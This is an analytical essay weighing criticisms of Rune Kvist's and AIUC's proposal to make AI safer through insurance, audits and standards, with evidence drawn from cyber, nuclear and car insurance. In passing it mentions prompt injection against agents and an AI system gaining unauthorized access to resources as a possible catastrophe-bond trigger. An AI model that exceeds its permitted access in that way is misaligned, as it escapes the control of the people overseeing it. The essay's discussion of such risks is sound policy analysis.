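# Criticisms of Rune Kvist's insurance-based approach to AI safety and catastrophic risk

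## What Kvist and AIUC propose

Rune Kvist is co-founder and chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. An AI agent is a system that makes decisions and acts without constant human oversight. Kvist argues that insurance, technical standards and audits can make AI safer faster than regulation can. Some critics doubt that insurers can price AI risk at all. Others accept that insurers can price ordinary failures, but think the worst outcomes would cost more than any insurer could pay.

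Kvist joined the AI developer Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). One AIUC co-founder, Brandon Wang, had already started a consumer underwriting business. The other, Rajiv Dattani, led insurance work as a partner at McKinsey and was then chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

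Kvist also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist warn that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident is possible. So it is fair to judge the proposal on how well it addresses catastrophic risks, as well as ordinary failures such as a chatbot misquoting a refund policy.

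### How insurance works

An insurer collects a fixed payment now, called the premium, and promises to pay for a loss later. The premium is based on the expected loss, which is how often a loss occurs multiplied by its average size. Suppose a company runs an AI sales agent with a 1 in 100 chance each year of leaking customer records, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer adds a margin for its costs, its capital and its uncertainty about the estimate, say $4,000, and charges $14,000. If the company then installs a safeguard that halves the chance of a leak, the expected loss drops to $5,000 and the insurer can cut the price. Kvist's whole proposal depends on that price cut, which is possible only if the insurer can tell a safer agent from a more dangerous one.

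Pooling makes the promise affordable. An insurer with 1,000 such policies collects $14 million a year and expects ten claims. If the leaks are independent, the premiums will cover the claims in roughly nine years out of ten. If all 1,000 agents run on the same underlying model and the leaks come from a fault in it, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it consists of a 1 in 100 chance of owing $1 billion at once. Insurers call these correlated losses. They can respond by holding far more capital or promising to pay much less.

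Customers cause trouble of their own. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the harm; insurers usually counter it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer attracts too many high-risk clients and charges them too little. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, an article that LawAI republished from the legal site Lawfare, lists the usual defenses: safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer practice, audits or direct monitoring, and refusal of some claims. (Cristian Trout is a researcher at AIUC. He did the work behind the article before he joined, and its views are not necessarily the company's.)

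Much of today's AI insurance is unintended "silent coverage", in which an existing policy neither names nor excludes AI losses and so has not priced them. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now cover is silent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI: No Section 230 for AI* (Parekh, 2026). Silent coverage protects policyholders but doesn't reward precautions, because the premium includes no charge for AI risk that precautions could lower. It is also shrinking. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Companies that lose silent coverage must buy explicit coverage or go without, and AIUC hopes to sell it to them.

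### The argument of "Underwriting Superintelligence"

Kvist and his colleagues made the general case in their July 2025 essay "Underwriting Superintelligence". They argue that an insurer that must pay when an AI system fails has a reason to learn how such systems fail and to set a standard requiring precautions. Auditors then check whether a company meets the standard. A company that does well gets cheaper cover and can show its customers both the certificate and the policy, so its competitors lose sales until they do the same.

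AIUC has written a standard, AIUC-1, and its auditors try to make agents fail, leak data or act dangerously. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview that shares the essay's title, Kvist and Dattani describe the audits as periodic, which matters because AI agents change often. Kvist told Goldman that agents that pass the audit could get better terms, just as drivers get better car insurance rates for airbags and anti-lock brakes.

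These ideas are not unique to AIUC. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) also describes how insurers reinforce model safety codes and reward safer practice with lower premiums. But he is writing about insurers withdrawing from AI, and insurers that have left the market can't offer those lower premiums.

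The argument depends heavily on customer demand, because an AI company that can sell just as well without insurance has little reason to submit to an audit. Trout and colleagues respond with an example from copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover its customers against copyright claims arising from its Copilot tools, and within months companies from OpenAI to Adobe had made similar promises. This is decent evidence that business customers value a promise to pay. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because Microsoft made the promise itself and no outside insurer inspected Copilot first. Trout and colleagues add that smaller vendors bought insurance to make equally credible promises, and had to adopt the safeguards their insurers required. This supports the argument much more directly, but they don't say how many vendors did so or which safeguards the vendors adopted.

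Kvist presents insurance as a third way between voluntary commitments and legislation. He says AI companies are already walking back their voluntary safety commitments. A company loses little by dropping a pledge, but an insurance contract puts money at stake.

Kvist argues that legislation is slow and that legislators know too little. Trout and colleagues expect government rules either to stifle innovation by being too broad or to become obsolete quickly. In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, an interview with Kvist alone, he calls it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act will take effect before AI surpasses humans. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner can. Kvist believes that standards and insurance markets process information about risk in real time, while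 regulation "freezes yesterday's knowledge into law".

The proposal still leaves a role for the state. An insurer prices only the harm that someone would have to pay for, and courts and legislatures decide who pays. Trout and colleagues therefore say that policymakers can help by assigning liability more clearly. In the Cosmos Institute interview, Kvist recommends the work of Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance who favors competing private bodies that set standards and audit companies under government oversight. He also cites the credit rating agency Moody's in 2008 as proof that private companies can fail at governance. AIUC-1 draws on public rules too, including the AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kvist mainly opposes detailed safety rules written by legislators, which is a narrower position than opposing any state role, and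 easier to defend.

His latest proposal moves further from an ordinary insurance market. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue that liability under existing common law will not be enough to manage frontier AI. They write that courts are slow and ill-equipped, and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. They propose a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) for frontier AI companies. It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research.

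The 2025 essay also sets targets for 2030 of $500 billion of AI cover, and $25 billion for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Cover is the most that insurers promise to pay, not the premiums they collect. Readers could easily mistake the $500 billion for annual premiums, because Goldman describes it as a market that would eclipse cyber insurance. At the rate in the sales-agent example, 1.4 cents for each dollar of cover, $500 billion of cover would bring in $7 billion a year.

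Even so, the targets are a long way off. Parekh reports that the reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. Reaching $500 billion would take 10,000 policies of that size, which is imaginable given how many businesses use AI. Reaching $25 billion for foundation model developers would take 500, but there are far fewer than 500 frontier developers, so each would need a policy many times larger. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the rival startup Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

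### Fire, electricity and cars

Kvist's confidence comes largely from history, mostly as told by his own side. Trout and colleagues start with Philadelphia, where the population grew tenfold in the eighteenth century and people lived in closely packed wooden houses. Owners could not assess their fire risk and did not bear the full cost when a fire spread to the neighbors. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first mutual fire insurer. It encouraged building in brick, spread fire prevention methods and improved firefighters' equipment. Kvist credits this model with the later growth of building codes and formal fire inspections.

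Electricity brought new fire hazards, and insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to study them, write standards and certify products such as lightbulbs. After the Second World War, demand for cars surged, and in 1959 insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute developed crashworthiness ratings, which compare how well vehicles protect the people inside them, and it lobbied for airbags.

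AIUC differs from these bodies in who owns and funds it, which the comparison tends to obscure. The Contributionship belonged to the people it insured. Insurers paid for the other two because they stood to save on claims. AIUC is a venture-funded company that sells its services to the firms it certifies. The mutual that Kvist and his co-authors proposed in 2026 is much closer to Franklin's model than AIUC is.

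Trout and colleagues write that the institute's work contributed to a 90% drop in car deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The 2025 essay puts the drop at 80%. An 80% drop leaves twice as many deaths per mile as a 90% drop.

A larger problem is that insurers' share of the drop is unknown. The institute opened in 1959, so it had no part in any earlier progress that century. Trout and colleagues themselves say that federal action followed within about ten years, and from then on ratings and federal rules affected the same cars. Roads, policing and emergency medicine changed too. Trout and colleagues claim only that the institute contributed, and they do not try to separate out its share. The 90% figure therefore reflects all causes combined. Insurers' share could be substantial, but the figure is not a sound estimate of what insurance can do for AI.

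The state is also more involved in the car story than a contrast between markets and regulation suggests. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that nearly every American state makes car insurance compulsory. Insurers' influence over drivers therefore rests partly on a legal duty to buy. Lobbying for airbags also ordinarily means asking the government for a rule. In the institute's case, insurers and regulators seem to have reinforced each other, with insurers moving first. That supports Kvist's claim about speed, but it gives much less support to the idea that insurance could improve safety without regulation.

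### What AIUC has done so far

AIUC came out of stealth in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round led by Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. Kvist told Goldman that Friedman had seen customers hesitate over GitHub's coding assistant because of intellectual property risks, and had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years. At launch AIUC said that its policies covered up to $50 million in losses and were backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Parekh counts it among the startups backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market. So others provide most of the capital for paying claims, while AIUC sets the standard, provides the testing and introduces customers to insurers.

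On February 11, 2026, the voice AI company ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first to go live with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 categories of risk. The policy covers financial losses from data leaks and from hallucinations, meaning false statements that an AI presents as fact, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The announcement doesn't name the insurer or give the policy's limit or price. In it, Kvist calls ElevenLabs the first "to prove this model works at scale". That claim is premature, because a certificate and a signed policy show only that at least one insurer was willing to take the risk on some terms. To show that the insurance model works, AIUC would need something like a record of claims, or a premium that fell because an agent became safer,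 and the announcement contains neither.

In September 2026, Neely (2026) reported in *AIUC $40m* that the company had raised $40 million. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, drew on Kvist's interview on the podcast Latent Space. He summarizes the premise as the view that a lack of trust, rather than a lack of capability, holds back AI adoption, and that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. That is four times the largest loss AIUC said it would cover when it launched.

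Critics make five main objections to the approach: that insurers lack the data to price AI risk, that insurance weakens the incentive to take care, that the worst losses cannot be insured, that certificates can mislead the people who rely on them, and that the approach does little to align frontier models.

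## Whether insurers can price AI risk and reduce it

Insurers have already tried something close to Kvist's plan, in cybersecurity. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, which pays for losses such as data breaches. Government and industry both expected insurers to gather claims data, find out which safeguards worked and give discounts to companies that used them. They also expected insurers to keep pace with attackers better than regulators could, because insurers update their policies every year. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that the market grew but the security benefits never came, and that AI insurance is likely to go the same way. (Daniel Schwarcz is a scholar of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff of cybersecurity policy.)

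### What happened in cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, start their explanation with missing data. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal information, beginning with a California law passed in 2002. Companies could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. As a result, they note, most early cyber policies covered only data breaches.

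Insurers' existing data went out of date quickly because attackers change their methods as defenses improve. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, rose far beyond what insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled many policyholders' premiums to keep up.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, with questions such as whether a company encrypts its data or requires a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication). A company can truthfully answer yes even if its encryption is poor or some of its old accounts lack the second check. A technical inspection costs money and annoys customers, who can go to a less demanding insurer. So most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid no less. This is the most damaging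 objection to Kvist's proposal, which depends on safer companies paying lower premiums.

Insurers have sometimes even made it harder to learn from an attack. They often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation, and some of these lawyers don't want a record of which safeguards the company had, because people suing the company could use it in court. Not having that record may reduce what the insurer pays, but it doesn't help prevent the next attack.

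Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder still. If a criminal uses an AI model to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played a part. Schwarcz and Wolff allow exceptions. Crashes of self-driving cars are visible and may be frequent enough for insurers to model, and a few insurers have sold performance guarantees for narrow AI systems for years.

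Kenneally shares these doubts. *Artificial Insurance* (2026) compared policies, risk controls and ways of measuring risk across 15 categories of AI risk, and found serious gaps in all three. Insurers' own behavior also suggests doubt. Allen cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Some of those insurers may plan to sell the cover separately, but insurers would have less reason to request exclusions if they were confident of their prices.

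Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, views cyber insurance more favorably. Insurers usually try to keep their loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, between 40% and 60%. Trout notes that the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion that year. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which moved staff to remote work and gave criminals new ways to attack.

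Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims from 2019, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report that Kvist co-wrote, also suggests that insurers could have reduced the surge by spreading multi-factor authentication much earlier. Profits don't settle the argument, because Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude premiums may keep insurers solvent but don't think such premiums make anyone safer.

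The July report has some more direct evidence about safety. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarter of cyber insurers widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which Trout and colleagues take as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims. But ranking insurers by their results will always produce a gap, and it tends to widen in a turbulent year. An insurer can also get good results by turning risky companies away, which leaves those companies as risky as before. The report also cites a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. This is more encouraging, though companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with.

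Cyber insurers have improved in recent years. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have settled on a few required safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. According to the July report, insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. If so, Schwarcz and Wolff overstate how little a company gains from good security today. But these improvements took the industry more than two decades, and AI is changing much faster.

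### Pricing an agent that has no claims history

AIUC's answer is to base premiums on red teaming, in which its auditors try to make agents fail, rather than wait for claims. On The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani described the results as "synthetic data" that insurers can put directly into their pricing models. The tests show how often an agent fails, and insurers already know what a data leak or a court case costs. Trout adds that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that live AI systems are much cheaper to stress-test than nuclear power plants.

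Dattani also concedes that insurers have no good way to collect data on AI losses, and that companies write off many small ones. Both sides therefore agree that claims data are missing, but disagree about how far tests can replace them.

Kvist says that certain kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in a first round of testing, and that the failure rate often falls by 90% after AIUC helps the company add safeguards, though he adds that there are "no panaceas". These figures suggest that many agents have flaws that are fairly easy to fix. But "up to 25%" is a maximum, and Kvist doesn't give an average or say how many companies the figure is based on.

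A hypothetical example shows what an insurer can do with such figures. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 attacks a year and 25% succeed. If 2% of the successful attacks cause a loss, and each loss costs $20,000, the insurer should expect five losses a year, costing $100,000. If safeguards cut the success rate to 2.5%, the expected cost falls to $10,000. Red teaming supplies only one of the four inputs:

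| Input | Value in the example | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | Records of the agent in use |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 25%, then 2.5% | Red teaming |
| Share of successes that cause a loss | 2% | Incident reports and claims, which are scarce |
| Cost of each loss | $20,000 | Past data leaks and lawsuits |

Errors in the other inputs can easily outweigh the improvement. If the agent faces 5,000 attacks a year, and 10% of the successful ones cause a loss, the expected cost after the safeguards is $250,000. That is 25 times what the insurer expected, and more than its estimate for the agent without safeguards. Even the success rate is uncertain, because real attackers may try methods that the testers didn't.

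Red teaming is more useful for comparing agents. If two agents do the same job and face similar attacks, and one fails ten times as often, its expected losses should be roughly ten times as high, whatever the other inputs are. An insurer could set its base prices crudely, by industry and size, and still offer a large discount for agents that do well in the tests. I think this is AIUC's best reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, but it works only if the failures testers find resemble those that cost money and the agent doesn't change much after the test.

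Trout and colleagues are more cautious in the July 2026 report than Dattani was. They concede that actuarial models, which predict future losses from past ones, will lag behind AI. They estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

Their pricing formula starts by multiplying the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design and safeguards, the industry and correlated losses, and adds a profit margin. They use red teaming to show how bad a failure could get, a narrower role than Dattani gave it. To estimate how often an agent fails in normal use, which they consider harder than estimating the cost, they would use separate evaluations that simulate ordinary work. They would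 like AI model providers to supply usage data, much as some car insurers track how their customers drive.

Pricing still depends heavily on judgment. If the insurer wants 20% of the premium as profit, the $10,000 expected loss in the example leads to a premium of $12,500. Multiplying that by 1.5 for a risky industry and by 1.2 for correlated losses raises it to $22,500, and testing the agent cannot show whether those two multipliers are right. According to the paper, correlated losses are the greatest source of uncertainty.

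Kvist also points out that someone always carries the risk, even without insurance. A hospital that deploys an AI system has already made a rough judgment that the benefits outweigh the danger, and Kvist expects insurers to judge better than thousands of separate non-experts. That is plausible and a good reason not to demand perfect prices, but it doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff, who compare insurers with regulators, who could require tests and incident reports from everyone. Insurers also sometimes underprice a new risk to win customers, and a hospital could mistake a cheap policy for evidence that a system is safe.

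### The nuclear estimates

Trout's most striking evidence that insurers can price a danger with little data comes from nuclear power. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A 1975 government report had estimated one per 20,000. Based on a 1992 study of the accident record, Trout concludes that the insurers were within the right order of magnitude and the government wasn't.

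The comparison is less fair than it looks. The premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the insurers had seen a serious accident that the government's analysts had not. Which estimate was closer also depends on what counts as an accident. Rose and Sweeting (2016) examined core melts worldwide and estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years. By that measure, the insurers' figure was about nine times too high and the government's about five times too low, so the government was closer. A broader count of accidents that damaged a reactor core gives eight in about 15,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per 1,900, which makes the insurers' figure closer.

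Older premiums support Trout better. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, a 1981 paper by the economist Wood, reviewed an estimate that a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner made in 1973, before the accident. Insurers were charging $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover at the higher levels. About 58% of that, or $580, was available to pay claims, which implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,700 of a claim at those levels. For an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, the premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 1,060, while the government study implied 1 in 33,000. The accident came after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers were off by a factor of about two and the government by a factor of about 66.

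This is only one accident, and Wood warns that the insurers never stated these odds. Their premiums may have included an extra charge for an unfamiliar risk. If so, the odds look accurate partly because the insurers were cautious and the danger turned out to be larger than engineers thought. Such caution would still be useful in an AI insurer. But insurers were offering only $95 million of cover at the time, so their prices are weak evidence about the worst accidents.

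Nuclear insurers also can't use an average for all reactors to reward the safer ones. They do that separately, by inspecting plants and varying premiums by up to about 40%. Trout reports that their ratings match those of regulators and industry inspectors fairly well. This is evidence that insurers can sometimes price individual safety, but it comes from a small number of plants that changed slowly, and an inspection of an AI agent can go out of date within months.

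### Whether insurance makes companies careless

Even a well-priced policy could make AI more dangerous through moral hazard, so insurers leave part of each loss with the policyholder. A company might pay a deductible of $50,000 plus 20% of the remaining loss, which comes to $90,000 on a $250,000 loss. The insurer can also monitor the company to notice when it drops a safeguard, and can refuse a claim if the company broke the terms of the policy, for instance through gross negligence.

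Deductibles and shared losses leave the insured company with less protection, and if the insurer refuses a claim, there may be nobody able to compensate an injured customer. The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard, and another in which drivers who agreed to monitoring became 30% safer. Insurance seems much more likely to improve behavior when the insurer monitors the policyholder.

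Trout mainly argues that moral hazard matters less when companies already take too little care. He thinks frontier AI companies do, because they are racing for a huge market and each fears falling behind. They also spend too little on safety research, because their rivals share the benefits. An insurer that covers several of these companies would gain from research that made them all safer, so it has more reason to fund it than any one company does.

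Companies may also be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. A safeguard that costs $2 million and halves the chance would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the company only $500,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would save $5 million in expected claims, so it would insist on the safeguard.

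But the company has little reason to buy the insurance either. The premium would have to exceed $10 million a year, and the company expects to lose only $1 million without it. This is a serious problem for a voluntary market, because the companies that most need an insurer's discipline are among the least likely to buy cover. Trout recognizes that overconfident companies buy too little insurance, and concludes that the government will probably have to make some cover compulsory.

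Trout also finds that insurance can do much less to reduce harm from small risks and product accidents, because customers already punish companies for those. AIUC mostly insures these risks today. Its testing may still help customers, who can't easily judge an AI agent themselves. But Trout's strongest arguments concern disasters, and they don't easily apply to smaller failures such as a chatbot leaking customer records.

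His last argument is that even crude premiums do some good. If an insurer charges by revenue or use, a company that deploys more agents pays more, which discourages it from expanding recklessly. This is true in principle, but the charge falls equally on safe and unsafe agents, and it may be too small to matter to a large AI company. Trout gives typical premiums for technology companies' liability cover as 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit, which is $150,000 to $1.5 million a year on a $50 million policy.

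Insurers can also require a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth. Trout suggests they could refuse to cover an AI agent that lacks protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Insurers need less knowledge to set a minimum requirement than to set an accurate discount, but they still need some, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they know which AI safeguards work best.

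### What both sides want from government

The two sides partly agree. Trout accepts that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings after a cyberattack, and says that only public policy can really fix this. Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all welcome California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to disclose their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff also want companies to report AI incidents, so that insurers and governments can learn what goes wrong and which safeguards help.

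Such data has helped reduce risk in medicine. Rising premiums in the 1970s led American anesthesiologists and their insurers to pool confidential claims and use them to write safer procedures. Doctors who adopted the procedures paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. According to the July 2026 report, deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts give the project much of the credit.

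Cyber insurers were much slower to cooperate, and several large ones formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to guard their data too unless someone pushes them to share it. In a report that also has Kvist's name on it, they recommend that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, which would supply some of the data his insurance market needs.

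They still disagree about what else the government should do. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to start requiring audits and tests now, without giving insurers another decade to try first. Trout would rather make AI developers liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of negligence, so that insurers gain more from preventing harm than from fighting lawsuits. He points to workplace injury rates, which fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly responsible for accidents.

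## Whether catastrophic and existential risks can be insured

Trout expects insurance to help most with disasters, but insurers are least willing to cover them. Kvist partly agrees. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that nobody yet knows how likely the most extreme AI losses are, and that the market may be unable to cover the largest of them. How much this weakens his proposal depends on the size of the loss.

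### Three sizes of loss

In their July 2026 report, Trout, Kvist and colleagues use "catastrophic" as insurers do, for rare events that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion. They call anything larger a societal-scale risk and consider it all but uninsurable by private markets. Extinction is a separate case because no institution can insure against it.

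| Size of loss | Past event of that size | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $50 billion | CrowdStrike software outage, 2024: tens of billions of dollars | Private insurers, up to a limit |
| More than about $50 billion | Covid-19 pandemic: roughly $20 trillion in the US | Mostly governments |
| Human extinction | None | Nobody |

Many people in AI policy use "catastrophic" for the middle row. So Kvist can say that catastrophes are insurable and a critic can deny it, even if they agree on which events can be insured.

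Readers questioned whether such risks could be insured as soon as "Underwriting Superintelligence" appeared. In an online discussion in July 2025, one critic argued that nobody could price the losses, because the damage has no clear upper limit and nobody knows the chance of something that has never happened. The critic compared existential cover to insuring yourself against losing at Russian roulette, since no payment could make up for the loss, and added that governments ban bioweapons research rather than ask insurers to price it.

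Defenders of the essay replied that private markets should price and cover the first $10 billion or more of losses, with the government paying for anything above that. They conceded the point about existential losses, but argued that audits and standards would prevent some catastrophes and so reduce many existential risks.

The critic is right that money can't compensate for extinction. The claim about pricing is too strong, since nuclear insurers priced accidents they had little experience of. But the reply changes the purpose of insurance. For the worst outcomes, all of its value would have to come from preventing them.

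### Why insurers hold back

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large they could be, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and whether customers know much more about the danger than insurers do. Two concern whether the market can offer adequate premiums and acceptable coverage limits. The last two concern public policy and the law.

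The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the test to generative AI. Allen reports that generative AI failed three criteria, raised some problems on five and did well on one. According to the Geneva Association's summary, it failed on maximum possible loss, average loss and unequal information. (Allen lists loss frequency instead of average loss at one point, apparently by mistake.) Past losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so an average is of little use to an insurer.

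These results don't prove that AI is uninsurable. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and expects AI losses to become frequent enough in the medium term for insurers to study. Allen also cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a dedicated market to grow as the cyber market did. This is a good argument about ordinary losses. More claims would help insurers estimate the average loss, but wouldn't reduce the largest possible loss.

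Correlated losses make an insurer's largest loss harder to cover. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If one faulty model can cause losses for most of an insurer's customers, each new policy can increase the worst loss by more than its premium adds to the funds available to cover it.

Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so. Allen also describes a table in the Geneva Association's report that compares 14 AI risks with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered, nine have limited cover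 and 90 are excluded.

Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers to exclude AI losses that they can't currently insure, such as those caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. This is prudent, but it leaves customers uninsured against a danger they can do little to control. The model provider may not pay much either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, although it protects customers separately against intellectual property claims. A company that pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. If its insurance had the recommended exclusion, it would bear the other $9.8 million.

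The developers have little insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to about $300 million in insurance for emerging AI risks, and Allen still used that figure in the summer of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. The private layer proposed in the 2025 discussion would be more than 30 times OpenAI's reported coverage.

Both companies have reportedly considered captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. A captive sets money aside, but it is a poor check on its parent. Trout would bar frontier developers from meeting an insurance requirement this way.

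### Combining private and public money

In Kvist's account, insurers would start by covering losses in the millions and, as they gained confidence, eventually cover losses in the tens of billions. The July report adds other sources of money for the larger losses: a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds sold to investors, and a government backstop, which would pay losses above what private insurers cover.

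The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. If that runs out, the country's reactor operators all contribute to a second layer, which Trout and colleagues put at about $13 billion. Kvist says the government takes over at $15 billion. The second layer rises with inflation, which may explain the difference. The act also caps what operators can owe. Congress has promised to act if the harm exceeds the cap, but it hasn't set money aside for this.

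On these figures, ordinary insurers supply less than 4% of the private money, and the nuclear industry supplies the rest. This makes the 2025 proposal more plausible in one respect, because $10 billion needn't come from insurance companies. But AI developers would then probably have to supply most of it.

The 2025 essay overstates the role of insurance at Three Mile Island by claiming that private insurance fully covered the cleanup. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the plant had $300 million of property insurance. Insurers did pay nearby residents' claims, but those were much smaller. Trout and colleagues are more accurate in the July report, where they write that the accident showed operators how much damage to their own plants was uninsured.

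Later events support the idea of a mutual. The operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share incident data, backed by a mutual that gave discounts for good practice. Serious incidents then declined sharply. The decline can't all be credited to the mutual, since federal regulators were supervising the same plants, but the operators clearly found the inspections worth paying for.

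Trout thinks a mutual would suit AI for similar reasons. One developer's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, so every member would have a reason to monitor the others. No single member would control the board. Trout suggests that if developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory and more or less force insurers to provide it through a shared pool.

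The main difficulty is that an AI mutual would have very few members. About 100 reactors share the nuclear layer, so each would owe roughly $130 million toward a $13 billion bill. Five frontier developers would each owe $2.6 billion toward the same bill, and they would owe it just after an AI disaster, when their share prices and sales might be collapsing.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put up cash, receive a yearly payment, and lose some or all of the cash if a specified disaster happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) suggest basing each developer's payment partly on an independent rating of its safety practices. They assume investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a yearly return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500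 million of cover. They think this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Even $5 billion is only a tenth of the threshold for societal-scale losses. The bonds also need a clear rule for when investors lose their money. Court judgments are accurate but slow. Measurable events, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. An AI disaster would probably also hurt technology stocks, so investors could lose money on the bonds and their stocks at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by shorting those stocks.

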